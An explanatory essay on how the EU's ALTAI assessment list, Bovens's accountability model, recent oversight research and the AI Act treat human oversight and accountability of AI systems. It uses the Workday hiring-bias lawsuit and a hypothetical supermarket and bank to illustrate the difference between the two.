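# Accountability and human oversight in assessment lists for trustworthy AI, and how their relation depends on where a system is used

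## What the lists assess, and what "accountability" and "human oversight" mean

An assessment list for trustworthy AI is a set of questions that an organisation or an auditor uses to judge whether an AI system meets stated requirements. The main European example is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* ("the EU list"). The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission set up in 2018, published it in July 2020 for organisations that want to assess their own systems. Human oversight falls under the first of its seven requirements, "human agency and oversight", and accountability is the seventh. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can intervene in it, stop it or decline to use it. Accountability means, roughly, that someone has to explain and justify their conduct to somebody else, who can judge it and impose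 consequences.

An organisation can have human oversight without accountability. For example, an employer may use software to score job applications, while a recruiter sees the scores, can move a low-scoring applicant back into consideration, and can switch the software off. This is human oversight, and it may be quite good. But if an applicant rejected with a low score asks why she was turned down, and nobody has to reply, the employer is not accountable to her.

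A lawsuit in California is similar in some ways, though the facts are in dispute. Derek Mobley, an American job-seeker, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use hiring software from the firm Workday, and got only rejections. According to *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* (Financial Express), one arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, and Mobley began to wonder who could be reading applications then. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson told the news site ITPro (*'The claims in the suit are false'*, 2026) that customers keep full control of their hiring and that "our tools are designed with human oversight at their core".

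Even if that is true, Mobley learns only who could have intervened, not who owes him an explanation. Workday's legal position makes that harder to establish. In a filing of 10 November 2026, the company argued that each customer configures the platform differently and that employers make their own decisions, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports. The judge, Rita Lin, had let most of the claims go forward in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but she has not yet decided whether millions of applicants may sue as a group. Whatever the outcome, Mobley is using the suit to find someone with the power to hold another party accountable.

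### Who fills in the EU list, and what comes out

The expert group recommends that a mixed team of developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers, and the front-line staff who will work with the system complete the assessment list. The team should first carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, covering areas such as discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression. They may then pick the questions that suit their system and add others for their sector. Many of the questions take the form "did you…?", and few are about oversight or accountability.

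The list also has an online version, which Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) describe in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*. Users choose from set options or type in text, and the tool returns a spider diagram (scores plotted on spokes around a centre) with a list of recommended steps. It does not show users how much each answer counts towards the score, or what happens to the text they typed. A favourable diagram is therefore hard to interpret, even for the organisation that received it. The expert group states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

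A self-assessment also does not in itself require anyone outside the organisation to read it, so a company can answer every question under "accountability" without showing the answers to anyone.

### From the 2019 guidelines to the 2020 list

The expert group had 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. It published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. The first is human agency and oversight, and the last is accountability. The other five cover safety and technical soundness, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fair treatment of people whatever their background, and benefit to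 society and the environment.

The third chapter contained a first assessment list, which the European Commission piloted from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to its *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The feedback came from two questionnaires (one for technical people and one for everyone else), fifty in-depth interviews with companies, and an open channel on the AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion platform, for sharing best practices.

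The participants evidently found the first version long and repetitive. The High-Level Expert Group on AI shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, used fewer adjectives open to interpretation, and separated legal obligations from recommendations, according to its website for the online tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The final list came out on 17 July 2020.

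The revision kept the seven requirements but rearranged the contents of the seventh, accountability. In 2019 it covered auditability (whether others can examine the system and its records), minimising and reporting negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress, meaning correction or compensation for a person wronged by a decision. The 2020 list has only two headings under accountability, auditability and risk management. Redress, the part a rejected applicant would care about most, is now under risk management.

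### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

The rough definition of accountability above comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to find out whether European Union institutions had the "accountability deficits" that critics complained of. He found the word too vague, because people used it for almost anything good in government, so he defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

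The process has three stages. The actor informs the forum about what they did and, if something went wrong, explains and justifies it. The forum then questions the actor and can challenge the information or the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement. Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bad publicity or a call to resign is enough, without any legal penalty, and someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. For example, an ombudsman who can only make recommendations is still a forum if parliament can act on them.

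Accountability in this sense is always to someone and about something. The recruiter may well have to explain to her manager how many vacancies she filled last quarter. This is a form of accountability, but it doesn't help the applicant. Bovens lists at least five sorts of forum for public bodies: political (voters, parliaments), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (disciplinary tribunals) and social (interest groups, clients). He is unsure about social forums because such groups often cannot judge or sanction anyone. A rejected applicant who complains by email is in much the same position.

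It can be just as hard to identify the actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who did what. In hiring, for example, the software firm designed the score, the employer chose how to use it, and the recruiter accepted the result. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, as courts often do, or start with the person at the top. It can also treat every member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is fair only in special cases such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate approach, though the forum must then work out who did what.

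Three neighbouring words need keeping apart from accountability:

- Responsibility is a matter of whose task or whose fault something is, and a person can be responsible for an outcome that nobody ever asks them about.
- Liability is a legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for a loss, which makes it one possible consequence of being held to account.
- Transparency makes information available, but Bovens does not count it as accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise the information.

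The glossary of the EU list defines accountability as being responsible for one's actions and able to explain one's reasons. The entry does not mention a forum.

Of the concepts related to accountability, control matters most for oversight. Bovens treats accountability as a form of control, but orders, incentives and laws also control what people do, without requiring anyone to justify themselves to a forum. A stop button is likewise a form of control without accountability. People usually exercise oversight before a system starts or while it is running, whereas an actor gives account mostly afterwards. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later treatment built on the same steps, allows that a forum may monitor an actor during the conduct itself, but still places accountability basically after the event. This difference in timing is not sharp, because an official who expects hard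 questions later may behave differently now, and Bovens counts this anticipation among the effects of accountability.

### Three arrangements of human oversight

The High-Level Expert Group on AI distinguishes three arrangements, and an organisation may tick more than one of them.

With a human-in-the-loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The recruiter would look at each application before the software's score took effect. According to the group's glossary, such intervention is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

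With a human-in-command, a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. They can also decide not to use it at all, or make sure that somebody can override its decisions. In the hiring example, this person is probably a director, who might decide not to use the software for senior posts.

The group defines human-on-the-loop as the capability for human intervention during the *design* cycle, together with monitoring of the system's operation. Read literally, this requires only monitoring once the system is running, although the phrase suggests a supervisor who can also step in when something looks wrong. A data scientist who removed a penalty for gaps in employment before the launch, and who now reads a monthly report on outcomes, would fit the definition even if she could not intervene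 in an individual applicant's case. A separate question covers the power to halt a running system, through a stop button or a procedure for aborting safely.

"A human oversees the system" can describe a recruiter with a veto over each case, an engineer who intervened last year, or a director who has never seen an application. These people have different powers, and a forum seeking an explanation would ask each of them different questions.

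### What "deployment context" means

According to the expert group's glossary, the degree of human oversight depends on the application area and the potential risk, and the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. Auditability also varies, because the group says independent auditors should be able to examine applications that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones. Both requirements therefore vary with where a system is used, but this does not show that the relation between them does. Finding out requires a more detailed description of the place of use than the name of a sector.

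A system's deployment context is the sector and organisation where people use it, along with the task, stakes and speed involved. Four features of this context most directly affect oversight and accountability.

The stakes are how much a wrong decision harms the person affected, and whether anyone can undo it. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant may deprive someone of a livelihood, while a poor film recommendation wastes an evening. High stakes are a reason for closer oversight. They also make it more likely that a forum exists, since legislatures and courts take an interest in employment that they do not take in films.

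Speed is the time between the system's output and its effect. A recruiter may have days to review an output, but someone who oversees software that blocks suspicious card payments has a fraction of a second for each one, which in practice rules out a human-in-the-loop. Speed affects accountability much less, because an investigator can read the records later if someone kept them.

"Who the overseer is" refers to the person's training, authority and professional standing. A doctor who reviews an AI system's diagnosis may have to answer to a medical disciplinary tribunal, which, according to Bovens, tries to establish how far the individual doctor met the standards of the profession. The doctor's profession provides this forum, but a recruiter or a temporary worker who clears a queue of flagged cases usually has no equivalent.

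Overseers answer day to day to whoever employs them. That may be the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), the provider (the one that developed it or placed it on the market) or an outside body such as a public inspectorate. An employee of the deployer reports to managers who may have bought the software to save time and may object if she switches it off. An inspector does not report to those managers. If Workday's account of its case is right, the overseers work for its customers, so Workday, as the provider, relies on the vigilance of people it does not employ and cannot hold to account.

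## How the EU expert group's list defines and tests each requirement

The EU list has five main questions on human oversight and eight on accountability. Organisations assess themselves and there is no pass mark, so the result depends heavily on what they can count as a "yes" under the wording of each question.

### The five questions on oversight

The High-Level Expert Group on AI places human oversight under the principle of respect for human autonomy. AI systems should support people's own decisions and uphold their fundamental rights, and oversight helps protect those rights. The glossary adds that oversight also serves to prevent "other adverse effects". In both cases, somebody watches the system to stop harm before it happens. The glossary entry doesn't cover explaining a decision to anyone afterwards.

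In the first question, the organisation ticks whichever of four options describe its system. Three are the human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command arrangements. The other is that the system is "self-learning or autonomous", which means roughly that it finds patterns in data without supervision or carries out tasks without outside influence. This option is an odd fit because it describes the software, while the other three describe people's role. An employer could tick only that option, which would mean that nobody oversees the system, and the printed list has no follow-up question about the lack of oversight.

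The next question is whether the overseers have had specific training in oversight. The expert group does not say what the training should contain, so a half-hour video would presumably be enough. Then the organisation must say whether it has "any detection and response mechanisms" for adverse effects on the end-user (here the recruiter) or the subject (the applicant). The fourth question is whether there is a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. The last is whether the organisation has taken specific oversight and control measures because the system is self-learning or autonomous. An employer whose software learns from each month's hires might test every update before using it.

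An employer could answer yes to all five oversight questions even if its recruiters accept every score without thinking. The list covers automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, in the neighbouring subsection on human agency and autonomy. There the expert group asks whether end-users might rely on the system too much and whether the organisation has procedures to prevent this. Since teams may pick the questions that suit their system, an employer could answer every oversight question and skip those on over-reliance.

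### The eight questions on accountability

Two of the accountability questions come under auditability. The organisation says whether it has mechanisms that make an audit easier, such as records of how developers built the system, where the training data came from, and what the system did and with what effects. It also says whether independent third parties can audit the system. The expert group adds that auditability does not always require opening up business models or intellectual property. Both questions cover only whether an audit is possible, so an organisation can answer yes to both without ever having been audited.

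The other six come under risk management. They are, in order:

- whether the organisation has foreseen any kind of external guidance or third-party auditing to oversee ethical concerns and accountability measures, and whether these outsiders stay involved after development;
- whether it has organised risk training, and whether the training covers the law that may apply;
- whether it has considered setting up an AI ethics review board or something similar;
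- whether it has a process for continuously checking its own adherence to the list, including a record of conflicts between requirements and the reasons for each trade-off;
- whether suppliers, end-users, subjects, distributors or workers can report vulnerabilities, risks or biases, and whether their reports lead it to revise its risk management;
- whether, if the system can adversely affect individuals, the organisation has put "redress by design" in place.

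An organisation must have *established* a process for outside reports, but it need only have *considered* an ethics review board. An employer that briefly discussed a board and decided against it can truthfully say yes. "Any kind of external guidance" is also loose, and one call to a consultant might satisfy it. This looseness is a pity, because the glossary sets a fairly high standard for the board itself. The board should have diverse members with an independent role, and the authority and information it needs for its task. Such a board could act as a forum in Bovens's sense, at least if somebody could impose consequences based on its findings.

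The term "redress by design" is also narrower than it sounds. The glossary defines it as setting up alternative systems or procedures, from the design phase, to detect, audit and correct wrong decisions by "a perfectly functioning system". The quoted wording is useful because a hiring tool may do exactly what its developers intended and still wrongly reject somebody. But the entry is only about correcting decisions and improving the system, and does not cover compensation or how the affected person would start the process.

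The expert group's questions on risk management omit part of its introduction to the topic. The group writes that whistle-blowers, NGOs and trade unions must have due protection when they report legitimate concerns. But the question on reporting covers only whether a process exists and whether it leads to changes, so an employer could answer yes and still punish a recruiter who used it.

The question on trade-offs has a smaller gap. It covers conflicts between "the 6 aforementioned requirements", which leaves out accountability, the seventh. Suppose an employer does not record when recruiters overrule the software, because it wants them to feel free to do so. This may help oversight, but it leaves an auditor with no record of those decisions. Under a literal reading of the question, the employer has to document this conflict only if it counts as one between "different ethical principles",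 which the question also covers.

Judged against Bovens's three stages of accountability, the eight questions mostly establish whether somebody could hold the organisation to account, rather than whether anybody does. Logs and development records can inform a forum, which is the first stage, and an outside auditor or a strong ethics board can question the organisation, which is the second. The questions cover very little of the third stage, judgement and consequences. None of them covers what happens to the organisation, or to anyone in it, if an auditor concludes that the hiring tool discriminates. Redress comes closest, because the organisation has to put the decision right.

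### Two descriptions of accountability in one document

The introduction to the seventh requirement, accountability, says that an organisation should have mechanisms that ensure responsibility for how it develops, deploys or uses the system. The organisation should manage risks in a way that it can explain to third parties and that they can audit. When the system has unjust effects, people should have "an adequate possibility of redress". This covers most of what Bovens requires, including explanation to outsiders and scrutiny by them.

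The glossary entry is more about conscience. It defines accountability as being responsible for one's actions and able to explain one's reasons. The expert group notes that the law sometimes requires this, and gives the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, under which organisations must secure personal data and report breaches. But accountability may also be an ethical standard with no legal consequences, as when a technology firm does not invest in facial recognition although no law forbids it. Such a firm may be behaving well, but it need not have explained itself to anybody. Under Bovens's definition, it is accountable only if campaigners, customers or others can question it and impose consequences for a bad answer.

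An employer meets the glossary's definition if its personnel director can give good reasons for using a hiring tool. To meet the introduction's definition, the employer also needs third parties who can examine the tool and a way for applicants to get a wrong decision corrected. The eight questions mostly follow the introduction, and only the sub-question on trade-offs calls for reasons.

Different members of the group revised the two passages, which may be why they do not match. The credits list Robert Kroplewski, Christoph Peylo and Stefano Quintarelli for the accountability section, and Nicolas Petit and Francesca Rossi for the glossary. Joanna Goodey and Fredrik Heintz revised human agency and oversight, so nobody is credited with both of the requirements compared here. The co-leads, Catelijne Muller and Andrea Renda, presumably read everything.

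The 2019 guidelines gave a third version of accountability, with four parts. The 2020 questions cover all four, but unequally. Auditability keeps its own heading and has two main questions. Reporting has one main question, and trade-offs have only a sub-question, under the one about a process for checking adherence to the list. Redress also has one main question, the last of the eight, which applies only to systems that can adversely affect individuals. Most of the remaining questions are about the organisation's internal management, such as training, boards and monitoring.

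### Where the two requirements touch

The expert group lists five other requirements between oversight and accountability, but the wording of the two overlaps in several places. In the question on external guidance, for example, outside auditors "oversee" ethical concerns and accountability measures. Their oversight differs from the recruiter's because they watch the organisation, perhaps including how well it supervises her, while she watches the software and can change what it does to an applicant.

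The reverse happens in the glossary entry on human oversight. After describing the three arrangements, the group adds that public enforcers must be able to exercise oversight "in line with their mandate". A data protection authority or a labour inspectorate is one such enforcer. In Bovens's terms, it is an administrative forum, and an employer that has to answer its questions is in an accountability relationship with it. So the entry covers both the person who can stop the system and the official who may later ask why nobody did. However, none of the five oversight questions is about public enforcers.

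The main question on logging comes under transparency, the fourth requirement, rather than under oversight or accountability. There the organisation says whether it adequately records the system's decisions or recommendations. Logging also appears as an example under auditability, and under technical robustness as a way of checking reliability. This is reasonable, since one set of records can serve several purposes, but the transparency question covers only what the system decided or recommended. An organisation can answer yes without recording that a recruiter moved an applicant up the ranking, or looked at a low score and agreed with it. An investigator could then reconstruct the score but not what the overseer did with it, which is the information that would connect oversight to accountability.

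The list treats explanations similarly. The expert group's introduction to explainability, also under transparency, says that the people affected must, as far as possible, receive and understand an explanation so that they can contest the decision. The question that follows is whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to its *users*. In the glossary, a user is someone who uses, supports or maintains the system, and a person affected by it is a "subject". An employer could therefore answer yes if it explained every score to its recruiters but told the applicants nothing.

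### Who has to answer, and who may overrule

None of the thirteen main questions or their sub-questions is about which person or post answers for the system. The organisation can describe its mechanisms, processes and training without naming anyone. Two questions elsewhere in the list come closer. Under privacy, the organisation can tick a box for having designated a data protection officer, the specialist who monitors its compliance with the GDPR. Under fairness, it says whether it has made clear "how and to whom" people can raise problems of bias. But the data protection officer does not necessarily answer for the hiring tool, and people who know where to send a complaint may still not know who must reply to it.

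The word "you" in the questions makes this worse, because the list is for organisations that develop, deploy, procure or use AI systems, and several of these may share one system. For a hiring tool, the software firm can say that it built a stop button, and the employer can say that it trained its recruiters. The thirteen questions don't require them to compare answers, so if each assumes that the other handles complaints, both can complete the list in good faith while the applicant has nobody to complain to.

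The list is less clear about whether the overseer has the authority to overrule the system. Its definition of human-in-command includes, as one possibility, "the ability to override a decision made by an AI system", and it is hard to see how a human-in-the-loop could intervene in every decision without some such power. An organisation that honestly ticks one of these boxes therefore implies that somebody can overrule the software. But the list has no separate question about this authority, or about whether a recruiter who overrules the score too often will have to justify herself to her manager or lose her bonus. The question on the stop button does not help much either, because stopping a system is different from reversing one of its decisions.

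More recent European texts are more explicit. Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also covers working conditions. An institution can use it to check whether an overseer's task description states the power to override, and whether she can halt the system without risk of reprisal.

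### What the online version adds

The web version has the same seven sections. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, text boxes beside the questions contain examples and references to the 2019 guidelines. Questions on a white background only describe the system, answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations at the end, and red text marks where an organisation rates its own compliance with a requirement. The final picture shows the "self-assessed level of adherence" to the seven requirements, so a high score for accountability partly reflects the organisation's own rating of its accountability.

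The expert group also promises that the results and recommendations are confidential and available only to the user. There is good reason for this, since an organisation that expects outsiders to read its answers has a motive to make itself look good. But it means that no regulator or works council sees the results unless the organisation chooses to show them.

The web version is less polished than the printed one in other respects. AI4Europe, an EU-funded platform for AI tools, describes it as a prototype and requires users to create an account, which lets them save and edit their own lists. On the tool's home page, the High-Level Expert Group on AI still describes accountability using the four parts from 2019. The home page, the start of the seventh section and the glossary therefore each describe accountability differently.

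### Two rules about context

The glossary entry on human oversight ends with two rules about where and how people use a system. Neither is written as a question, so a team can complete the list without applying them.

The expert group says that an organisation may need more or less oversight depending on the application area and the potential risk, but it does not say which areas call for a human-in-the-loop or how much risk is too much for a human-on-the-loop. It also describes oversight as supporting "other safety and control measures", which suggests that a recruiter's oversight, however careful, cannot replace a tool that works.

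The other rule is that, all other things being equal, less human oversight calls for more extensive testing and stricter governance. For example, a bank whose software blocks card payments without human checks should test it more thoroughly before launch and govern it more strictly afterwards. Because other things must be equal, the rule applies only when comparing systems with similar risks. A film service with almost no oversight needs stricter governance than it would if somebody were checking its recommendations, but not stricter governance than a hospital needs.

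This rule is the closest the list comes to stating how oversight and accountability relate, but its meaning depends on what "governance" covers, and the glossary defines only *data* governance. The expert group calls the three arrangements of oversight "governance mechanisms", so governance in the broad sense includes oversight. But the rule makes sense only if the stricter governance is something other than oversight. The best reading is probably that it means audits, ethics boards, reporting channels and redress, in which case weak oversight increases the need for accountability. But it could also mean internal controls that involve no outside forum, such as requiring two managers to approve each software update.

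The rule applies to the oversight that a human *can* exercise, and the word "can" is ambiguous. In the card-payment case the limit is physical. An employer with 40,000 applications might also say that its recruiters can't read them all, when it could hire more recruiters or advertise fewer jobs at once. If the rule covers this case too, an employer can save money on oversight and make up for it with audits. The wording does not rule this out, but it gives little support to the idea that oversight and audits are interchangeable. The group does not say that strict governance makes poor oversight acceptable, or that good overseers make audits unnecessary.

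### A hiring tool and the thirteen questions

Suppose that a supermarket chain and a bank both use the same software to score job applications from 0 to 100. The software updates itself every month, using data on which applicants the managers hired. The supermarket has invested in its recruiters, and the bank in its paperwork. Their answers might look like this:

| Main question | Supermarket chain | Bank |
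|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | | |
| 1. Type of system and arrangement | Self-learning, with a human-in-the-loop: a recruiter reads every application before the score takes effect | Self-learning only: the software rejects everyone below 60 |
| 2. Training for overseers | Two days, with practice on past errors | None |
| 3. Detection and response | Recruiters flag odd scores and correct them the same day | Nobody checks the scores while the software is running |
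| 4. Stop procedure | Any recruiter can pause the scoring and work by hand | None |
| 5. Measures for self-learning | Recruiters test each monthly update first | Updates take effect automatically |
| **Accountability** | | |
| 6. Mechanisms for audits | Deletes the scores after a week and has no data on the software's origins | Keeps scores, outcomes, software versions and the sources of the training data |
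| 7. Independent audits possible | The contract with the software firm forbids them | The contract allows them |
| 8. External guidance or auditing | None | An audit firm examines the tool before launch and every year after |
| 9. Risk training | None beyond learning to use the tool | Managers learn about the risks and about discrimination law |
| 10. Ethics review board | Nobody has raised the idea | Has one, with outside members |
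| 11. Monitoring adherence to the list | Filled it in once, before launch | A committee repeats it every quarter and records its trade-offs |
| 12. Reports from others | No channel for applicants or suppliers | Applicants, staff and suppliers can report faults |
| 13. Redress by design | A rejection is final | Rejected applicants can take a written test, which two managers mark |

If passing means giving a satisfactory answer to every main question, the supermarket passes oversight and fails accountability, and the bank does the reverse. If the software scores an applicant too low, she still has a good chance at the supermarket, because a trained recruiter will read her application. But if the recruiter also misjudges her, she can do nothing, and within a week nobody will be able to find out what happened. At the bank, the software will certainly reject her, but she may still get the job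 if she knows about the written test and has time to take it, and if the vacancy is still open.

However, the bank's failure is not clear-cut. Its directors decided to use the software and could presumably decide to stop, and its ethics board considers the wider effects, so a generous assessor might judge that the bank has human-in-command oversight. The reporting channel might also count as a detection and response mechanism, since complaints reveal adverse effects. And when two managers mark the written test and reinstate an applicant, they override the software. An organisation cannot correct wrong decisions unless somebody has the power to overturn them, so an employer with working redress always has a little human oversight, even if it comes late.

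The supermarket's human oversight counts for much less toward accountability. Its recruiters are workers who flag odd scores, which arguably counts as reporting biases under question 12, although their reports stay inside the company. Otherwise, good oversight has not made the supermarket accountable to applicants, because recruiters can catch errors without keeping records, admitting an auditor or answering letters.

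The expert group's rule on testing and governance is also meant for cases like the bank's, which has little human oversight and, on paper, strict governance. An assessor can't tell from these thirteen answers whether the bank has done enough testing, because the questions on accuracy and reliability come under the second requirement, technical robustness and safety. To apply the rule, the assessor would have to read three parts of the list together and then decide, without further guidance, how many audits make up for the absence of a recruiter.

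## The view that oversight and accountability are separate duties

People who regard oversight and accountability as separate duties would expect results like those of the supermarket and the bank. They see oversight as a control that reduces harm while a system is running. A recruiter who catches every wrong score has overseen the system well even if nobody outside the company hears about it. They see accountability as a duty an organisation owes to others, so an employer has to explain its rejections to the applicants, courts or regulators entitled to ask, whether or not the software made a mistake.

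Doing well at either oversight or accountability does not make up for doing badly at the other. After a disaster, a company may hand over complete logs, answer every question honestly and pay compensation. It has accounted for itself properly, but the people it harmed would probably rather someone had stopped the system in time.

On this view, an organisation also can't pass its accountability on to its overseers. An employer can delegate checking scores but must still account for the rejections, much as a company that hires a bookkeeper still owes the tax. If a recruiter approves a bad rejection, her manager may raise the mistake with her, but the applicant's complaint is against the employer. Otherwise, an employer could easily avoid accountability by assigning a junior employee to check the scores.

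Another, practical argument is that the two kinds of failure need different repairs. If recruiters keep missing errors, the employer can train them, give them more time or redesign the screen. These changes don't help an applicant whose letter goes unanswered. She needs the employer to keep records and assign somebody to reply. An assessor who gave a single mark for both duties could not tell the employer which repair to make.

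### Oversight as a control loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, gives the most detailed recent account of oversight as a control. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

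This definition doesn't require overseers to explain themselves, or anyone to hear the explanation. An employer that answered every applicant's letter would improve its oversight in this sense only if the letters led somebody to correct the scores. Oversight must also be "deliberate", which means that the organisation must designate overseers and train them, so a recruiter who happens to notice an odd score is not yet an overseer.

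Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone. A recruiter who overrules half of all scores at random would catch many errors but also introduce new ones.

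The framework has two main layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, the people who do the task with it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the goal of oversight, any supporting technology, the overseers, and the rules and resources they work with. The main example is a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The emergency doctors who read its warnings are in the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the doctors' diagnoses and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. The layers separate roles rather than people, so a radiologist who uses the tool and also overrides its false alarms is in both.

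Overseers repeatedly monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The researchers model this cycle on control loops in engineering, such as a thermostat that keeps adjusting the heating according to its effect so far. In the hospital, a radiologist sees that the tool has missed a bleed, judges that the patient is in danger, decides to override the tool and changes the report. The safety officer goes through the same steps more slowly, using performance figures for many patients, and a committee may then limit the tool to certain groups. Overseers may also legitimately decide to do nothing.

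For this cycle to work, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. These preconditions do not include a duty to answer to patients or regulators, which is good evidence for the separate-duties view. But the researchers do not argue for that view. They call oversight a pillar of the "safety and accountability infrastructure" for AI, and their template for planning oversight has a place to record the reasons for each decision, for accountability and audits. In their account, then, oversight produces material that others can use to hold the organisation accountable.

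They also divide the oversight layer itself by the kind of intervention:

- In the **real-time layer**, people correct or stop individual outputs before these do harm, as the radiologist does when she changes a patient's report.
- In the **systemic layer**, people look at many cases together and retrain or redesign the system, or change the way the organisation uses it.
- In the **compliance layer**, people intervene to enforce legal and contractual obligations.

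People in one layer can pass work to people in another. A radiologist can correct an error in a patient's report but can't fix the model, so if she keeps seeing the same error, she can tell the developers. Some problems are visible only in the systemic layer. For example, a hiring tool may score women slightly too low on average, but no recruiter would notice this from one application. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

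### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act has rules on both duties, so it is a good test of whether legislators can keep them apart. Article 14 covers the powers that people need over a high-risk system, such as the power to reverse an output. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the stated aim of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim is close to Gaube and colleagues' definition and does not include giving explanations.

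Article 26 covers deployers, such as the employer that uses a hiring tool. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is stricter on authority than the EU list. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

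The same article contains several duties that look more like accountability. The deployer must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, and it must cooperate with the authorities. When it suspends a risky system, it must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. The legislators put the two kinds of duty in one article but gave them to different people. Individual overseers appear only in the paragraph on assigning oversight, and the duties to keep logs, inform people and cooperate belong to the deployer.

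Much of the same paperwork serves both oversight and accountability. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends more specific evidence: a named reviewer, the decisions she may take, what triggers an intervention, where she can escalate a problem, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An employer needs this evidence to run its oversight properly, and an investigator would later want nearly all of it to find out why nobody intervened.

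The word "accountability" appears in Article 17, which applies to providers. Every provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for complying with the law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* lists thirteen required elements, including record-keeping, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities and customers. The last is an "accountability framework", which sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for the other twelve.

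An accountability framework of this kind is not enough to establish accountability as Bovens defines it, which requires a relationship with a forum. The framework helps with the problem of many hands, since a court or regulator can look up who was in charge of testing, but the provider can write it without naming anybody who may question those people. Article 26 has no equivalent for deployers, so a software firm has to write down which of its managers is responsible for what, while an employer that uses the software to reject people only has to appoint competent overseers.

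Article 27, which requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, is harder to classify as either oversight or accountability. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let these deployers refer to or copy parts of a data protection assessment they have already done. The amendments also require the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI, to write a questionnaire that simplifies the work. A deployer that uses the impact assessment to find risks in advance is doing something close to oversight. If a regulator later compares the assessment with what happened, the same document serves accountability.

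The right to an explanation is the clearest case of accountability to an individual. Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that based a decision about her on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

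A rejected applicant therefore has a claim against the employer, not against the recruiter who approved the score, as one would expect if oversight and accountability are separate duties. However, an explanation is only the first of Bovens's three stages. If the applicant finds it unconvincing, she still needs a court or an authority that can question the employer and impose consequences.

The Act supports the view fairly well, although oversight has its own article while the accountability duties are scattered over several. Corrêa and colleagues say that accountability is "not a focus" of the Act because the Act does not directly regulate liability for AI systems. They also think that assigning oversight to particular people makes it easier to hold those people liable. That would weaken the claim that accountability stays with the organisation, although Article 26 does not transfer the deployer's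 own duties to its overseers.

### When the duties apply, and the standards behind them

Most of these duties are not in force yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Articles 14, 17, 26 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product safety laws, such as medical devices. The legislators said they postponed the obligations mainly because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late.

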